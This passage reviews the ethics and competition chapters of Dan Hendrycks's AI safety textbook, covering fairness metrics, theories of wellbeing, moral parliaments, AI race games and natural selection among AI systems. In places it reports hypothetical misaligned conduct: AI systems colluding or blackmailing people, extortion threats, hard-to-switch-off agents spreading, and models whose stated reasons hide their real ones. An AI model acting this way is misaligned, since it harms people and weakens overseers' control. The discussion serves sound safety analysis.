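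Hendrycks addresses power at the end of chapter 4, where he suggests including citizens in decisions about technology. He argues that this improves decisions, because people who bear the risks have better incentives and diverse groups often judge well. Lazar and Nelson would want citizens included even where this did not improve the decision, because people have a claim to a say in what others impose on them. This disagreement is part of a wider divide between AI safety and AI ethics.

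The difference affects how someone would use STAMP, because every analysis starts with someone listing the losses to prevent. In the Anthropic case, the organizations whose systems the models entered had no part in drawing the boundary, and the two that Anthropic could reach learned of the breach from Anthropic itself. A narrow analysis would focus on repairing the boundary. On the wider view, outsiders should also help decide what risk a private test may impose on them and when they must be told. This is relatively easy to arrange for a loss that nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as a breach or a pandemic, but much harder when a system benefits some people at the expense of others, because they may never agree on which losses to list.

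## What AI systems should aim at: the ethics chapter

Developers who could make an AI system reliably pursue any goal would still have to choose the goal. Hendrycks takes up that choice in chapter 6. He opens with seven goals that many people would accept together, including doing what the user says, doing what is fair, doing what a democratic process decides, and making people happy. These goals conflict when a user asks for something unfair or a majority votes for something that makes people miserable. He then examines the main candidates and finds a fault in each.

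### Law and fairness

Law has a democratic authority that no ethical theory can match, since citizens can vote and campaign to change it. It also records what generations of people learned from settling serious disputes, and it uses both rules and standards. A *rule*, such as a $200 fine for driving above 70 miles an hour, is hard to misread. But it penalizes a driver who speeds up briefly to avoid a pedestrian, and not one who drives around a blind bend at the limit. A *standard*, such as a ban on unreasonable driving, handles both cases but leaves more for the judge to decide. Hendrycks suggests using specific rules where an AI system might misunderstand an instruction, and standards where it might look for loopholes.

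However, the law doesn't address many things that matter. An AI system that only obeyed American law could publish someone's home address or leave a stranger to drown. Democracies have also passed laws that their citizens later found immoral, including laws that permitted slavery. And many laws depend on what a person knew or intended, which may make no sense for a machine. Hendrycks therefore treats obedience to the law as a minimum.

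His main example on fairness is COMPAS, software that more than 100 American jurisdictions used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that it disproportionately labelled Black defendants as higher risk than white defendants with nearly identical records. Its creators replied that its risk levels were accurate. Both could be right, because they were using different definitions of fairness. The chapter explains three:

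- *Statistical parity* requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group.
- *Equalized odds* requires the same rate of false positives, and of false negatives, in each group.
- *Calibration* requires predicted probabilities to match what happens, so that of the people rated at 60 percent risk, 60 percent reoffend.

A hypothetical example shows how they conflict. A tool rates 100 people from each of two groups as high or low risk, and 60 percent of those rated high risk reoffend, compared with 10 percent of those rated low risk.

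| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 60 people, 36 reoffend | 20 people, 12 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 40 people, 4 reoffend | 80 people, 8 reoffend |
| Wrongly rated high among those who do not reoffend | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Wrongly rated low among those who reoffend | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, yet innocent people in group 1 are four times as likely to get a high rating as those in the other group. It also breaks statistical parity, since one group gets 60 high ratings and the other gets 20. Hendrycks reports a theorem that no classifier can satisfy all three definitions unless the groups' true rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. But perfect predictions would not be enough here, because a perfect tool would still break statistical parity by giving 40 high ratings in one group and 20 in the other.

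Deleting race or sex from the data seldom helps. When developers removed sex from an algorithm that matched donated organs to patients, women remained at a disadvantage because body size and blood chemistry still indicated sex. Hendrycks recommends independent audits and *participatory design*, in which the people a system will affect help design it. Developers still have to decide which kind of error matters most, since no fairness metric can determine that.

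### Economic growth

Businesses fund most AI development, so AI systems will pursue commercial goals unless somebody intervenes. Hendrycks takes the case for letting them do so seriously. Richer countries tend to have longer lives, better education and more freedom, and a growing economy can pay for both a hospital and a school. Under strong assumptions, free trade also leads to a *Pareto efficient* outcome, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The assumptions include perfect information, no dominant firms and no *externalities*, which are effects on people outside the transaction. AI may violate several of them. For example, a powerful model is expensive to train but cheap to offer to another customer, which favours a few large companies.

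An efficient outcome can still be bad. Suppose a reader would pay up to $20 for a book and the seller would accept as little as $10. At a price of $15, each gains $5. An AI system that could work out the reader's limit would charge $20, and the seller would gain the whole $10. The total gain is the same at both prices, so maximizing it gives no reason to prefer either one, even though a poor reader needs the $5 more than a rich seller does.

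Gross domestic product has similar gaps as a target, since it leaves out unpaid parenting and most of the value of Wikipedia. The profit motive can also encourage recklessness, even without competition. Hendrycks imagines a company whose invention would make every employee a thousand times richer but has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The company might take the risk because bankruptcy limits its own losses but not the harm to others.

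### Theories of wellbeing

If money is only a proxy for how well people's lives go, designers could aim at wellbeing directly. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. *Hedonists* hold that it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. *Objective goods* theorists hold that several things improve a person's life whether or not the person cares about them, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. A third group holds that people live well when they get what they prefer.

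Hendrycks applies each theory of wellbeing to a chatbot. A chatbot built on hedonism would entertain its users or steer them towards choices that bring lasting pleasure. One built on objective goods would urge them to finish projects and learn things. One built on preferences might treat continued use as proof of satisfaction, and could learn to act friendly and then distant to keep users coming back. Critics of hedonism think it neglects knowledge and friendship, while critics of objective goods think it is elitist to tell people with no interest in art that their lives are lacking.

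The theories also differ on whether an AI system could have wellbeing. A future system that had preferences but no feelings would have wellbeing under the theory based on preferences, but not under the one based on feelings. Hendrycks suggests asking such systems about their own welfare and letting them opt out of tasks, partly because an unhappy system might have a motive to turn against people.

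### Preferences as a target

*Revealed preferences* are the preferences people show by their choices. Using them avoids paternalism, since nobody else decides what is good for a person. *Inverse reinforcement learning* can train AI systems on these preferences by working out which goal would explain a person's observed behaviour. But choices don't always show what people want. A chess player who loses did not want to lose, and a smoker who lights a cigarette may sincerely want to quit. Choices can also result from false information or manipulation. Manipulation poses a deeper problem for anyone who equates wellbeing with satisfied preferences, because on that view, a person is doing well if an AI system trains them to want junk food and they then get it.

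*Stated preferences* are what people say they want, and they are the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Weakness of will affects them less, but people may give the answer that sounds admirable. It is also unclear which ones should count. Hendrycks asks whether to include the wishes of the dead, a wish for a neighbour to suffer, and a parent's wish that their children get what they want, which would count the children's wishes twice. Some choices, such as becoming a parent, may change what a person wants so much that it is not obvious whether the earlier or the later preferences should decide.

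*Idealized preferences* are what someone would want if suitably informed. A shopper who hates exploitation but doesn't know that a product involved it would buy a different one if fully informed. Hendrycks imagines an impartial AI adviser with detailed knowledge of supply chains that could provide this information. The procedure for idealizing preferences is hard to specify, because two reasonable methods might give different results for the same person, or a result the person dislikes. If someone who loves country music would "ideally" prefer opera but is miserable listening to it, it seems wrong to insist on opera. Hendrycks concludes that preferences matter but can't be the whole target.

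*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes this criticism further. It identifies two common assumptions in the field: that a system aligned with one person should maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and that a system aligned with many people should do the same for their combined preferences. The paper argues that researchers can't solve familiar problems, such as antisocial or changing preferences, unless they stop treating preferences as basic. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and partly form them while interacting with AI. Someone may want another video tonight, more sleep this month and a less distracted life, and a recommendation system can strengthen the first wish until the others fade. If alignment only means satisfying expressed preferences, a system that changes what its users want can count as aligned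 just as much as one that respects them.

Defenders of preferences have two replies. The first is that designers could discount any wish that a person would reject on learning how it arose. This would deal with the worst manipulation, but it is a form of idealization and needs the procedure that nobody has specified. The second is that the alternatives have a similar problem. Somebody has to draw up a list of objective goods, and that list could be mere prejudice if they don't consult what people want. This reply supports using preferences as evidence about what is good for people, but not maximizing them, which is what the critics attack. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that these difficulties are not unique to AI.

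### Happiness and the artificial conscience

People often make choices that are bad for their own happiness, so Hendrycks considers having AI systems pursue happiness directly. This requires a *wellbeing function*, which scores any situation by how good it would be for the people in it. Researchers have trained rough versions on videos and on short texts. In one example, a runaway train is about to hit three people, and pulling a lever would make it hit one person instead. A text model scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and doing nothing at −7.9.

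A developer could use such a function as a check on a system with some other goal, which Hendrycks calls an *artificial conscience*. The system estimates how much reward each action will bring. If an action's wellbeing score falls below a threshold, the conscience subtracts a penalty from that estimate. His example is Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which answered a ten-year-old girl's request for a challenge by suggesting that she touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger. He gives this a wellbeing score of −6. Suppose the assistant expected a reward of 8 from that suggestion and 5 from a harmless one. With a threshold of −5 and a penalty of 10, the reward estimate for the dangerous suggestion drops to −2, so the assistant picks the harmless one.

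A powerful system whose goal is to maximize happiness might resort to *wireheading*, stimulating everyone's pleasure directly with electrodes or drugs. Most people reject this idea even though it would feel wonderful. The artificial conscience is safer because it only rules actions out. But it is also a proxy, so the system it supervises might learn to find harmful actions that it scores too highly.

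### Adding up wellbeing

Most decisions help some people more than others. Voting may not settle them, since three people with three different favourites produce a tie, and *Arrow's impossibility theorem* shows that no method that uses only rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Hendrycks therefore turns to *social welfare functions*, which combine everyone's wellbeing into one number for society. Suppose outcome A gives two people wellbeing of 10 and 2, and outcome B gives them 6 and 5.

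| Function | A: (10, 2) | B: (6, 5) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: the sum | 12 | 11 | A |
| Prioritarian: the sum of square roots | 4.58 | 4.69 | B |
| Maximin: the lowest value | 2 | 5 | B |

A *utilitarian* function counts every unit of wellbeing equally. It still tends to favour giving money to the poor, because an extra dollar does more for them. *Maximin*, which Hendrycks takes from the philosopher John Rawls, considers only the worst-off person. That makes it vulnerable to a grouch who reports misery whatever happens. *Prioritarian* functions lie between the two. They count every gain, but a gain to someone badly off counts for more. One formula covers the whole range:

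W = (*w*₁^(1−γ) + *w*₂^(1−γ) + … + *w*ₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ).

Each *w* is one person's wellbeing, and γ sets how much priority the worse off get. At γ = 0 the formula is the plain sum, and at γ = 0.5 it is twice the sum of square roots. Near γ = 1 it ranks outcomes as a sum of logarithms would, and as γ grows without limit it approaches maximin. For the two outcomes above, the higher-ranked one switches from A to B at a γ of about 0.34. A designer who uses the formula has to state how much equity is worth by choosing γ, but the formula doesn't determine which value is right.

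At the end of the chapter, Hendrycks tentatively guesses that AI systems should maximize a prioritarian function in which wellbeing means happiness or objective goods. Two problems make this difficult.

The first comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Hendrycks presents as a reason to choose the sum. It requires society to be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, even when the options are gambles. Suppose somebody is indifferent between a certain wellbeing of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The square-root function gives the certain option 2.24 and the gamble an average of 1.58, so it ranks the certain option higher even though the only person affected is indifferent. A prioritarian can reply that protecting people from very bad outcomes justifies this ranking, but Hendrycks does not make that argument.

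The other problem is measuring wellbeing, because a prioritarian needs to know where zero lies on the scale. If 10 is added to everyone's wellbeing, so that A becomes (20, 12) and B becomes (16, 15), the sum and the minimum rank the outcomes as before, but the sum of square roots is now higher for A, at 7.94 against 7.87. The wellbeing models that Hendrycks hopes to use with his favoured function learn only which of two situations is more pleasant, so they can't show where zero lies. A negative score, such as −4.6, also has no real square root.

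### Deciding under moral uncertainty

Since none of these targets is clearly right, Hendrycks asks how a person or an AI system should act while unsure. In his example, Alex can save his friend Jordan by lying to a murderer who asks where Jordan is hiding. Alex divides his confidence among three theories: utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's wellbeing; *deontology*, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do; and *contractarianism*, which judges acts by rules that people would agree to live by.

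| | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Contractarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex's confidence in the theory | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Moral value of lying | +500 | −1,000 | +100 |
| Value weighted by confidence | +300 | −300 | +10 |

Under *My Favourite Theory*, Alex follows the theory he finds most likely, utilitarianism, and lies. This approach is simple but ignores how much is at stake. Someone who is 51 percent confident in a theory under which an act is mildly good would do it even if they were 49 percent confident in a theory under which it is monstrous.

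*Maximizing expected choice-worthiness* takes the stakes into account by adding up the bottom row. The total is +10, so Alex lies, but moving one percentage point of his confidence from utilitarianism to deontology would change the total to −5. The numbers are also partly arbitrary. Some theories only rank actions, and others forbid lying absolutely, which suggests a value of minus infinity that would outweigh everything else. A very large finite value causes a milder version of this problem, since a theory with 0.01 percent of Alex's confidence and a value of 1,000,000 still contributes 100.

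In a *moral parliament*, each theory gets delegates in proportion to Alex's confidence in it, here 60, 30 and 10. The delegates bargain and then vote. Under majority rule the utilitarians would always win, so Hendrycks recommends *proportional chances voting*, in which an option's share of the votes is its chance of being chosen. If nobody changed sides, there would be a 70 percent chance that Alex would lie. Delegates who can't accept a 30 percent chance of the other result have a reason to look for a compromise, such as withholding the truth without stating a falsehood.

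Alex can only imagine what the delegates would say, and he may imagine what suits him. An AI system could run the debate instead. Its designers would choose the theories, give each a number of seats and train a model to speak for each one. The models would discuss a proposed action, negotiate and vote, and a separate system that acts in the world would follow the result. People could read transcripts of the debate and change the seats as moral opinion changed. Delegates could also represent groups of people rather than theories, for example residents, commuters and environmentalists in a decision about public transport.

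Hendrycks's best argument for the scheme is that it guards against errors. A system that compares millions of actions by one theory will tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. An extreme plan, such as devoting the world's resources to happy digital minds and leaving humanity worse off, might rate highly under one theory but would also have to be acceptable under all the others.

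He concedes that choosing the theories and allocating their seats would be contentious, and that models might represent their theories inaccurately. His voting rule also has a problem. If bargaining fails, a theory with 1 percent of the seats determines the outcome of 1 percent of votes. A system that made a million such decisions would follow a fanatical minority of that size about 10,000 times. A designer could bar any option that most delegates consider disastrous, but that would bring back some of the majority rule that the lottery was meant to avoid.

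Whether the parliament provides redundancy also depends on how the delegates are built. If they all run on the same model, they may share a blind spot, just as safeguards with a common weakness fail together. Using models from different developers would help. Transcripts offer less protection than they seem to, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. For decisions that can wait, a designer could have the system ask people when the parliament is divided, which keeps the benefit of considering several theories without leaving the outcome to chance.

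### What models know and what they value

Hendrycks had worked on machine ethics well before the textbook. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples that tests whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgments. Its five parts cover justice, virtue, duty, wellbeing and common sense. In one example from the part on duty, someone asks a friend to walk the dog, and the model judges whether "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a reasonable excuse. In the part on wellbeing, the model gives each situation a score, and the researchers check only whether the scores put pairs of situations in the right order.

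Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the examples. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded examples that caused much disagreement. Many examples come in nearly identical pairs with different answers, so that a model can't succeed by relying on single words. Hendrycks and colleagues found that models at the time had low but promising performance.

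The ETHICS dataset deliberately avoids moral dilemmas and divisive subjects such as capital punishment. It can show that a model understands why breaking into a building is usually wrong, but it doesn't help with the conflicts that fill chapter 6. A model can also know what people approve of without acting on it. Hendrycks's own group later found that ETHICS scores rise closely with general capability, so a high score may show little more than skill at predicting text.

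*Utility Engineering* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote after the textbook, examines models' preferences rather than their knowledge. The researchers gave language models choices across many scenarios and tested whether a single *utility function*, a consistent scale of value, could explain their answers. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would fail, because no scale can rank the three that way. They also examined how models valued gambles. If a model valued one outcome at 10 and another at 4, it should value an even chance of each at 7.

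They found that models' preferences became more coherent as the models became more capable, and concluded that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to steer more autonomous systems. They call for research on analysing and controlling such values. This complicates chapter 6, where Hendrycks mostly writes as if designers will choose a system's aims and then build them in. If training produces values by default, a developer who postpones that choice ends up with a system that has whatever values emerged.

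The chapter's own distinctions are a reason for some caution, though. The study measures stated preferences, which may not match behavior, in models as in people. Consistent answers to a questionnaire are evidence of an orderly pattern in a model's stated preferences, but finding out whether the same pattern guides an AI agent through a long task requires a separate test.

### Present harms and the safety–ethics divide

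The textbook leaves out much of what researchers in AI ethics study. In the introduction, Hendrycks says that others already cover many present harms well, and lists malfunctions, misinformation, privacy breaches, reduced social connection and environmental damage. He does not list bias among the omissions, and chapter 6 includes a section of about eleven pages on fairness because it is one of the things people say AI should aim at. The book also mentions present harms elsewhere, but usually to illustrate something else. For example, chapter 3 uses a healthcare algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients to explain proxies.

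Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 relevant papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. They found that 16.9 percent of safety-ethics author pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent in networks where the researchers had shuffled the field labels at random.

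The divide is real but less complete than these figures suggest. By the same classification, 51 percent of those regular authors had published work with keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the most connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of that concentration would exist in this network without any divide. Co-authorship also can't show whether researchers read one another's work.

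Roytburg and Miller trace the separation to two complaints. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers say that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a model. The textbook does more to address the second complaint. Chapter 6 defines fairness precisely in several ways, usefully explains where these definitions conflict, and recommends audits and participatory design, which come from the ethics tradition. The textbook has no real answer to the first complaint. Good coverage of present harms elsewhere is a fair reason to limit the scope of a long book, but it doesn't resolve a complaint about which harms get scarce resources.

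The textbook therefore connects the two fields only partly, mostly by bringing ideas from ethics into a book about safety. Roytburg and Miller used the textbook's website as a source for their list of safety keywords. They describe safety researchers as treating alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as asking whose interests a system serves. Chapter 6 contains both approaches without reconciling them. In participatory design, nurses and patients can object to what designers propose. The AI version of the moral parliament instead uses models as delegates to represent them, and Hendrycks doesn't explain how people could challenge a delegate that misrepresents them.

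## Competition, cooperation and governance

Even if every developer chose good aims for its systems, competition could lead to an outcome that none of them wanted. Chapter 7 covers such *collective action problems*, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. One of Hendrycks's examples is a Californian forest whose trees average more than 350 feet. If they were all 200 feet shorter, each would get the same sunlight using far fewer resources, but if only one tree stayed short, the others would shade it.

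### Why each developer cuts safety

Hendrycks starts with the *prisoner's dilemma*. The police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year in jail, and if both confess, each serves three. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing means less jail time whatever the partner does, so both confess and serve three years instead of one.

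Two AI developers can be in the same position. The jail terms above come from the textbook, but the payoffs below are an added illustration. The first number in each pair is A's payoff.

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts safety | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by cutting safety and 3 by being careful. If B cuts safety, A gets 1 by also cutting it and 0 by being careful. Cutting safety is therefore A's *dominant strategy*, the better choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. This result is a *Nash equilibrium*, because neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

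Hendrycks suggests changing the payoffs or making the players care about each other. If a regulator fined developers more than 2 points for cutting safety, each developer would do better by being careful, whatever the other did.

### Playing more than once

Rivals usually meet repeatedly, which lets each punish the other. Suppose each developer starts out careful but cuts safety forever once the other has done so. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the current one. Staying careful brings 3 in every round, worth 3 / (1 − δ) in total. Cutting safety brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperation holds when the first total is at least as large as the second, which means

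δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Hendrycks explains in words how future punishment can sustain cooperation, but doesn't calculate this threshold. With his jail terms, it would be one third.

The calculation shows that cooperation between AI companies could break down if one of them expects the race to end soon. A company that sees a 60 percent chance that the next model will settle the race can give later rounds a weight of at most 0.4, which is below the threshold for cooperation, so it cuts safety. Secrecy could also undermine cooperation, because if the rival takes one extra round to notice the cheating, the cheater collects the payoff of 5 twice and the threshold rises to about 0.71.

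Hendrycks warns that repetition alone does not guarantee cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, neither can later punish a betrayal in it, so both betray. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments between strategies for the repeated game. *Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move, won very often. It rarely outscores its partner, but it does well on average if enough other players cooperate.

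Other strategies exploit the victim's interest in continued cooperation. An *extortionist* mostly responds in kind but sometimes defects, though rarely enough that the victim still does best by giving in. Hendrycks describes a tail risk in which an AI system creates sentient digital minds and threatens to torture them. An AI that cared impartially about all sentient beings would be especially vulnerable to this threat. He concedes that the probability may be low. The game offers little evidence about that probability, since it shows only that extortion can benefit the extortionist under simple rules.

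### From two rivals to many

Hendrycks models corporate races with an attrition model, a kind of auction in which each company bids the risk of catastrophe it will accept. The highest bidder wins the prize unless the catastrophe happens. He reports that two equally informed rivals would push each other to a 33 percent risk. If three such races followed one another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all three would be about 30 percent. But he calls this a toy model, and it assumes that companies want the prize as much as they fear the catastrophe.

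Military races fit the *security dilemma*. One state arms to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and arms in response, and both end up in more danger.

Cooperation is harder in larger groups. Suppose a safety project costs a developer 4 and produces benefits worth 10, shared equally among all developers. If there are two developers, one that funds a project gets back 5, so it comes out ahead even if the other funds nothing. If there are ten, it gets back only 1. If all ten funded a project, each would gain 6 overall, but any one of them could stop paying and gain 9 instead. This is *free riding*, and if everyone does it, they all get nothing.

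Hendrycks applies this reasoning to two scenarios from chapter 1. One is an accidental war, which he calls a *flash war*, and the other is a runaway economy, where automating counts as free riding. Letting AI systems negotiate on people's behalf would not necessarily help, because the systems would have the same incentives as the people they represented. He recommends social norms and regulation that penalize free riding.

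### Cooperation that backfires

Chapter 7 then covers five mechanisms that can make cooperation last, four of which come from the biologist Martin Nowak. In the table, *c* is the helper's cost of doing a favour and *b* is the recipient's benefit from it.

| Mechanism | When it supports cooperation | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | The chance of meeting again exceeds *c*/*b* | AI systems prefer one another because people return favours slowly |
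| Indirect reciprocity | The chance of knowing someone's reputation exceeds *c*/*b* | AI systems blackmail people or gain from seeming ruthless |
| Kin selection | Relatedness exceeds *c*/*b* | Copies and variants of a model favour one another |
| Group selection | *b*/*c* exceeds 1 + (largest group size / number of groups) | AI systems become hostile to outsiders, including people |
| Institutions | Penalties outweigh the gains from defecting | AI systems corrupt the institution or take it over |

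For example, if a favour takes 2 units from the giver and is worth 5 to the recipient, direct reciprocity requires a more than 40 percent chance that the two will meet again. The last column shows why Hendrycks doesn't regard cooperative AI as a complete solution. AI systems that worked well together could also collude against people.

The textbook illustrates the role of institutions with figures from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Peace is worth 5 to each side, victory over a peaceful neighbour 10, defeat −100 and war −50, so attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. An authority that takes 15 from a victor and 200 from each side in a war makes peace the better choice in every case. However, the textbook's table for a world without this authority gives peace a value of 105, because it adds 100 for trade. Neither side would then gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour,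 so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Whether AI developers are in a similar position matters for the whole chapter.

### Why rational parties still fight

Fighting wastes resources, so two rational parties should usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Hendrycks illustrates this with a customer who trips in a shop and has a 60 percent chance of winning $40,000 from the owner in court. Each side would pay $10,000 in legal fees. The customer can expect to gain $14,000 from a trial and the owner to lose $34,000, so both would prefer any settlement between those amounts.

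*Bargaining theory* explains why they might go to court anyway. One reason is poor information. If the customer believed their chance of winning was 90 percent and the owner believed it was 30 percent, the customer would demand at least $26,000 and the owner would offer at most $22,000. Better information could make a settlement possible again, but each side has a reason to bluff. AI may make the information problem worse, since governments can't easily tell how capable a rival's systems are.

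The other main reason is a *commitment problem*, in which a party can't credibly promise to keep an agreement. Hendrycks describes three kinds:

- A *power shift* gives the declining side a reason to fight now. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning today, so it can expect 50 from a war. If its chance will soon fall to 20 percent, its rival could then expect 70 from a war and would leave it at most 30 in a settlement. The rival can promise more today, but nothing would force it to keep the promise.
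- A *first-strike advantage* makes waiting dangerous, because the side that attacks first is more likely to win.
- An *indivisible* prize rules out a compromise. Hendrycks imagines a training system that would let its owner dominate the world but would lose its advantage if the parties split it up. One side could sometimes pay the other to give up its claim, but perhaps not for a prize that large.

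He adds that inequality and envy can cause conflict even when a bargain is available. Because status is relative, abundance from AI would not end competition for it.

### Does competition breed selfish AI?

The chapter ends with what competition might do over many generations of AI systems. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection needs only three conditions, none of which requires genes:

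- *Variation*: individuals differ.
- *Retention*: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- *Differential fitness*: some variants spread more than others.

Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three conditions. Companies build many kinds of system, reuse earlier designs and data, and copy whatever sells. The argument comes from his paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which the textbook quotes on the first condition. In the quoted passage, he considers the gradual spread of many specialized systems more likely than the sudden appearance of one all-powerful system.

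The *Price equation* describes how the average of a trait *z* changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(ω, *z*) + E_ω(Δ*z*).

Here ω is the number of copies an individual leaves, relative to the average. The first term measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how much the trait changes during copying, giving more weight to individuals that leave more copies.

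Suppose half of all AI agents are hard to switch off because businesses depend on them. Companies make an average of 1.2 copies of each of these agents and 0.8 of each other agent. The first term is 0.1, so the share of agents that are hard to switch off rises from 50 to 60 percent in one generation, and to about 88 percent after five. But if developers removed the trait from one in six copies of these agents, the second term would be −0.1 and the share would stay at 50 percent.

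In this theory, a trait is *selfish* if it helps an individual's information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends harm. The lancet liver fluke, for instance, makes infected ants climb grass stalks, where sheep eat them, so the parasite can continue its life cycle. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI systems that reduce human control by helping people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. Hendrycks expects selfishness to spread because altruism is unstable. In a population of foxes that share their food, one that steals during a famine will leave more offspring.

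Selection can also favor parts of a system that harm the whole. Some genes spread by harming the organism that carries them. Similarly, if an AI agent divides a task among sub-agents, they might pursue their own parts at the expense of the original goal.

The three conditions are easy to meet, which is also a weakness of the argument. Hendrycks says video-conferencing software meets them, and selection in that market mostly produced cheaper and more reliable products. When the conditions are met, some traits will spread, but which ones depends on what people and organizations reward when they choose systems.

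The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich pressed this objection in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people choose with foresight which animals reproduce and can favour obedient ones. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision, and he accepts that people could change what makes AI systems spread. The two sides disagree about whether competing companies would choose well. Buyers can easily see that an agent is cheap but may be unable to tell whether it only appears safe.

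Hendrycks also applies the term "selection" too loosely to companies. He describes researchers who neglect safety because they expect careful companies to lose, but admits that no selection has taken place. Those researchers are responding to incentives, which game theory already explains. The evolutionary argument adds the most where AI systems copy or modify themselves with little review, or where buyers can't observe the traits that matter.

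### Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma?

Much of chapter 7 treats AI races as prisoner's dilemmas, in which a developer would cut safety even if it knew its rival would not. In a *stag hunt*, each side prefers to maintain safety if the other does, and cuts it only out of fear that the other will. Hendrycks mentions the stag hunt only briefly, as the game that results when the prisoner's dilemma is changed so that suspects are punished for confessing. The political scientist Robert Jervis showed in 1978 that the security dilemma can take either form.

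The developers' own estimate of the danger can determine which game they are in. Suppose that if either developer cuts safety, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each of them 25. This takes 2.5 off every payoff in the earlier table except when both are careful:

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| A cuts safety | 2.5, −2.5 | −1.5, −1.5 |

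A now prefers to be careful if B is careful, but should be careful only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will be. If A thought the chance of disaster was below 8 percent, it would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. If each careless developer added a separate 10 percent risk, A would do better to be careful whatever B did. Two companies with the same technology can therefore be in different games because they disagree about the risk.

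In the academic literature, the answer also depends on costs and risks. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes a 2019 argument by Amanda Askell and colleagues that well-meaning developers face a prisoner's dilemma if responsible development costs anything extra. It adds that credible signals can make cooperation easier when the game is repeated. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers avoid a cost and move faster, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains.

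*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each round is what game theorists call a *deadlock*, rather than a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, so both would rather be unsafe together than safe together. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe get an average of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe get 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent, both would do better by always being safe, even though being unsafe still gets them more in each round. A company that judges the race one product at a time may therefore miss a danger that builds up over many products.

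*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if their governments fear the technology enough to give up the chance of getting it first.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, since Anthropic gave up a commitment that could have left it behind. But it also fits a stag hunt, in which holding back alone is the worst outcome.

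In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and committed Anthropic to taking the first step on its own. *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk endorsed the call. Employees of leading AI companies had already expressed support in July, in a statement on pacing the frontier from 1,386 of them, cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

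A stag hunt would explain companies' calls for a joint slowdown well, because each company in a stag hunt wants to slow down if the others do. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to slow down, and it gives up little by endorsing a joint slowdown. Accepting outside evaluators is better evidence of a stag hunt because it makes cheating easier to detect, although it does not slow anything by itself. A more decisive test would be whether a company kept to a slowdown after confirming that its rivals had slowed.

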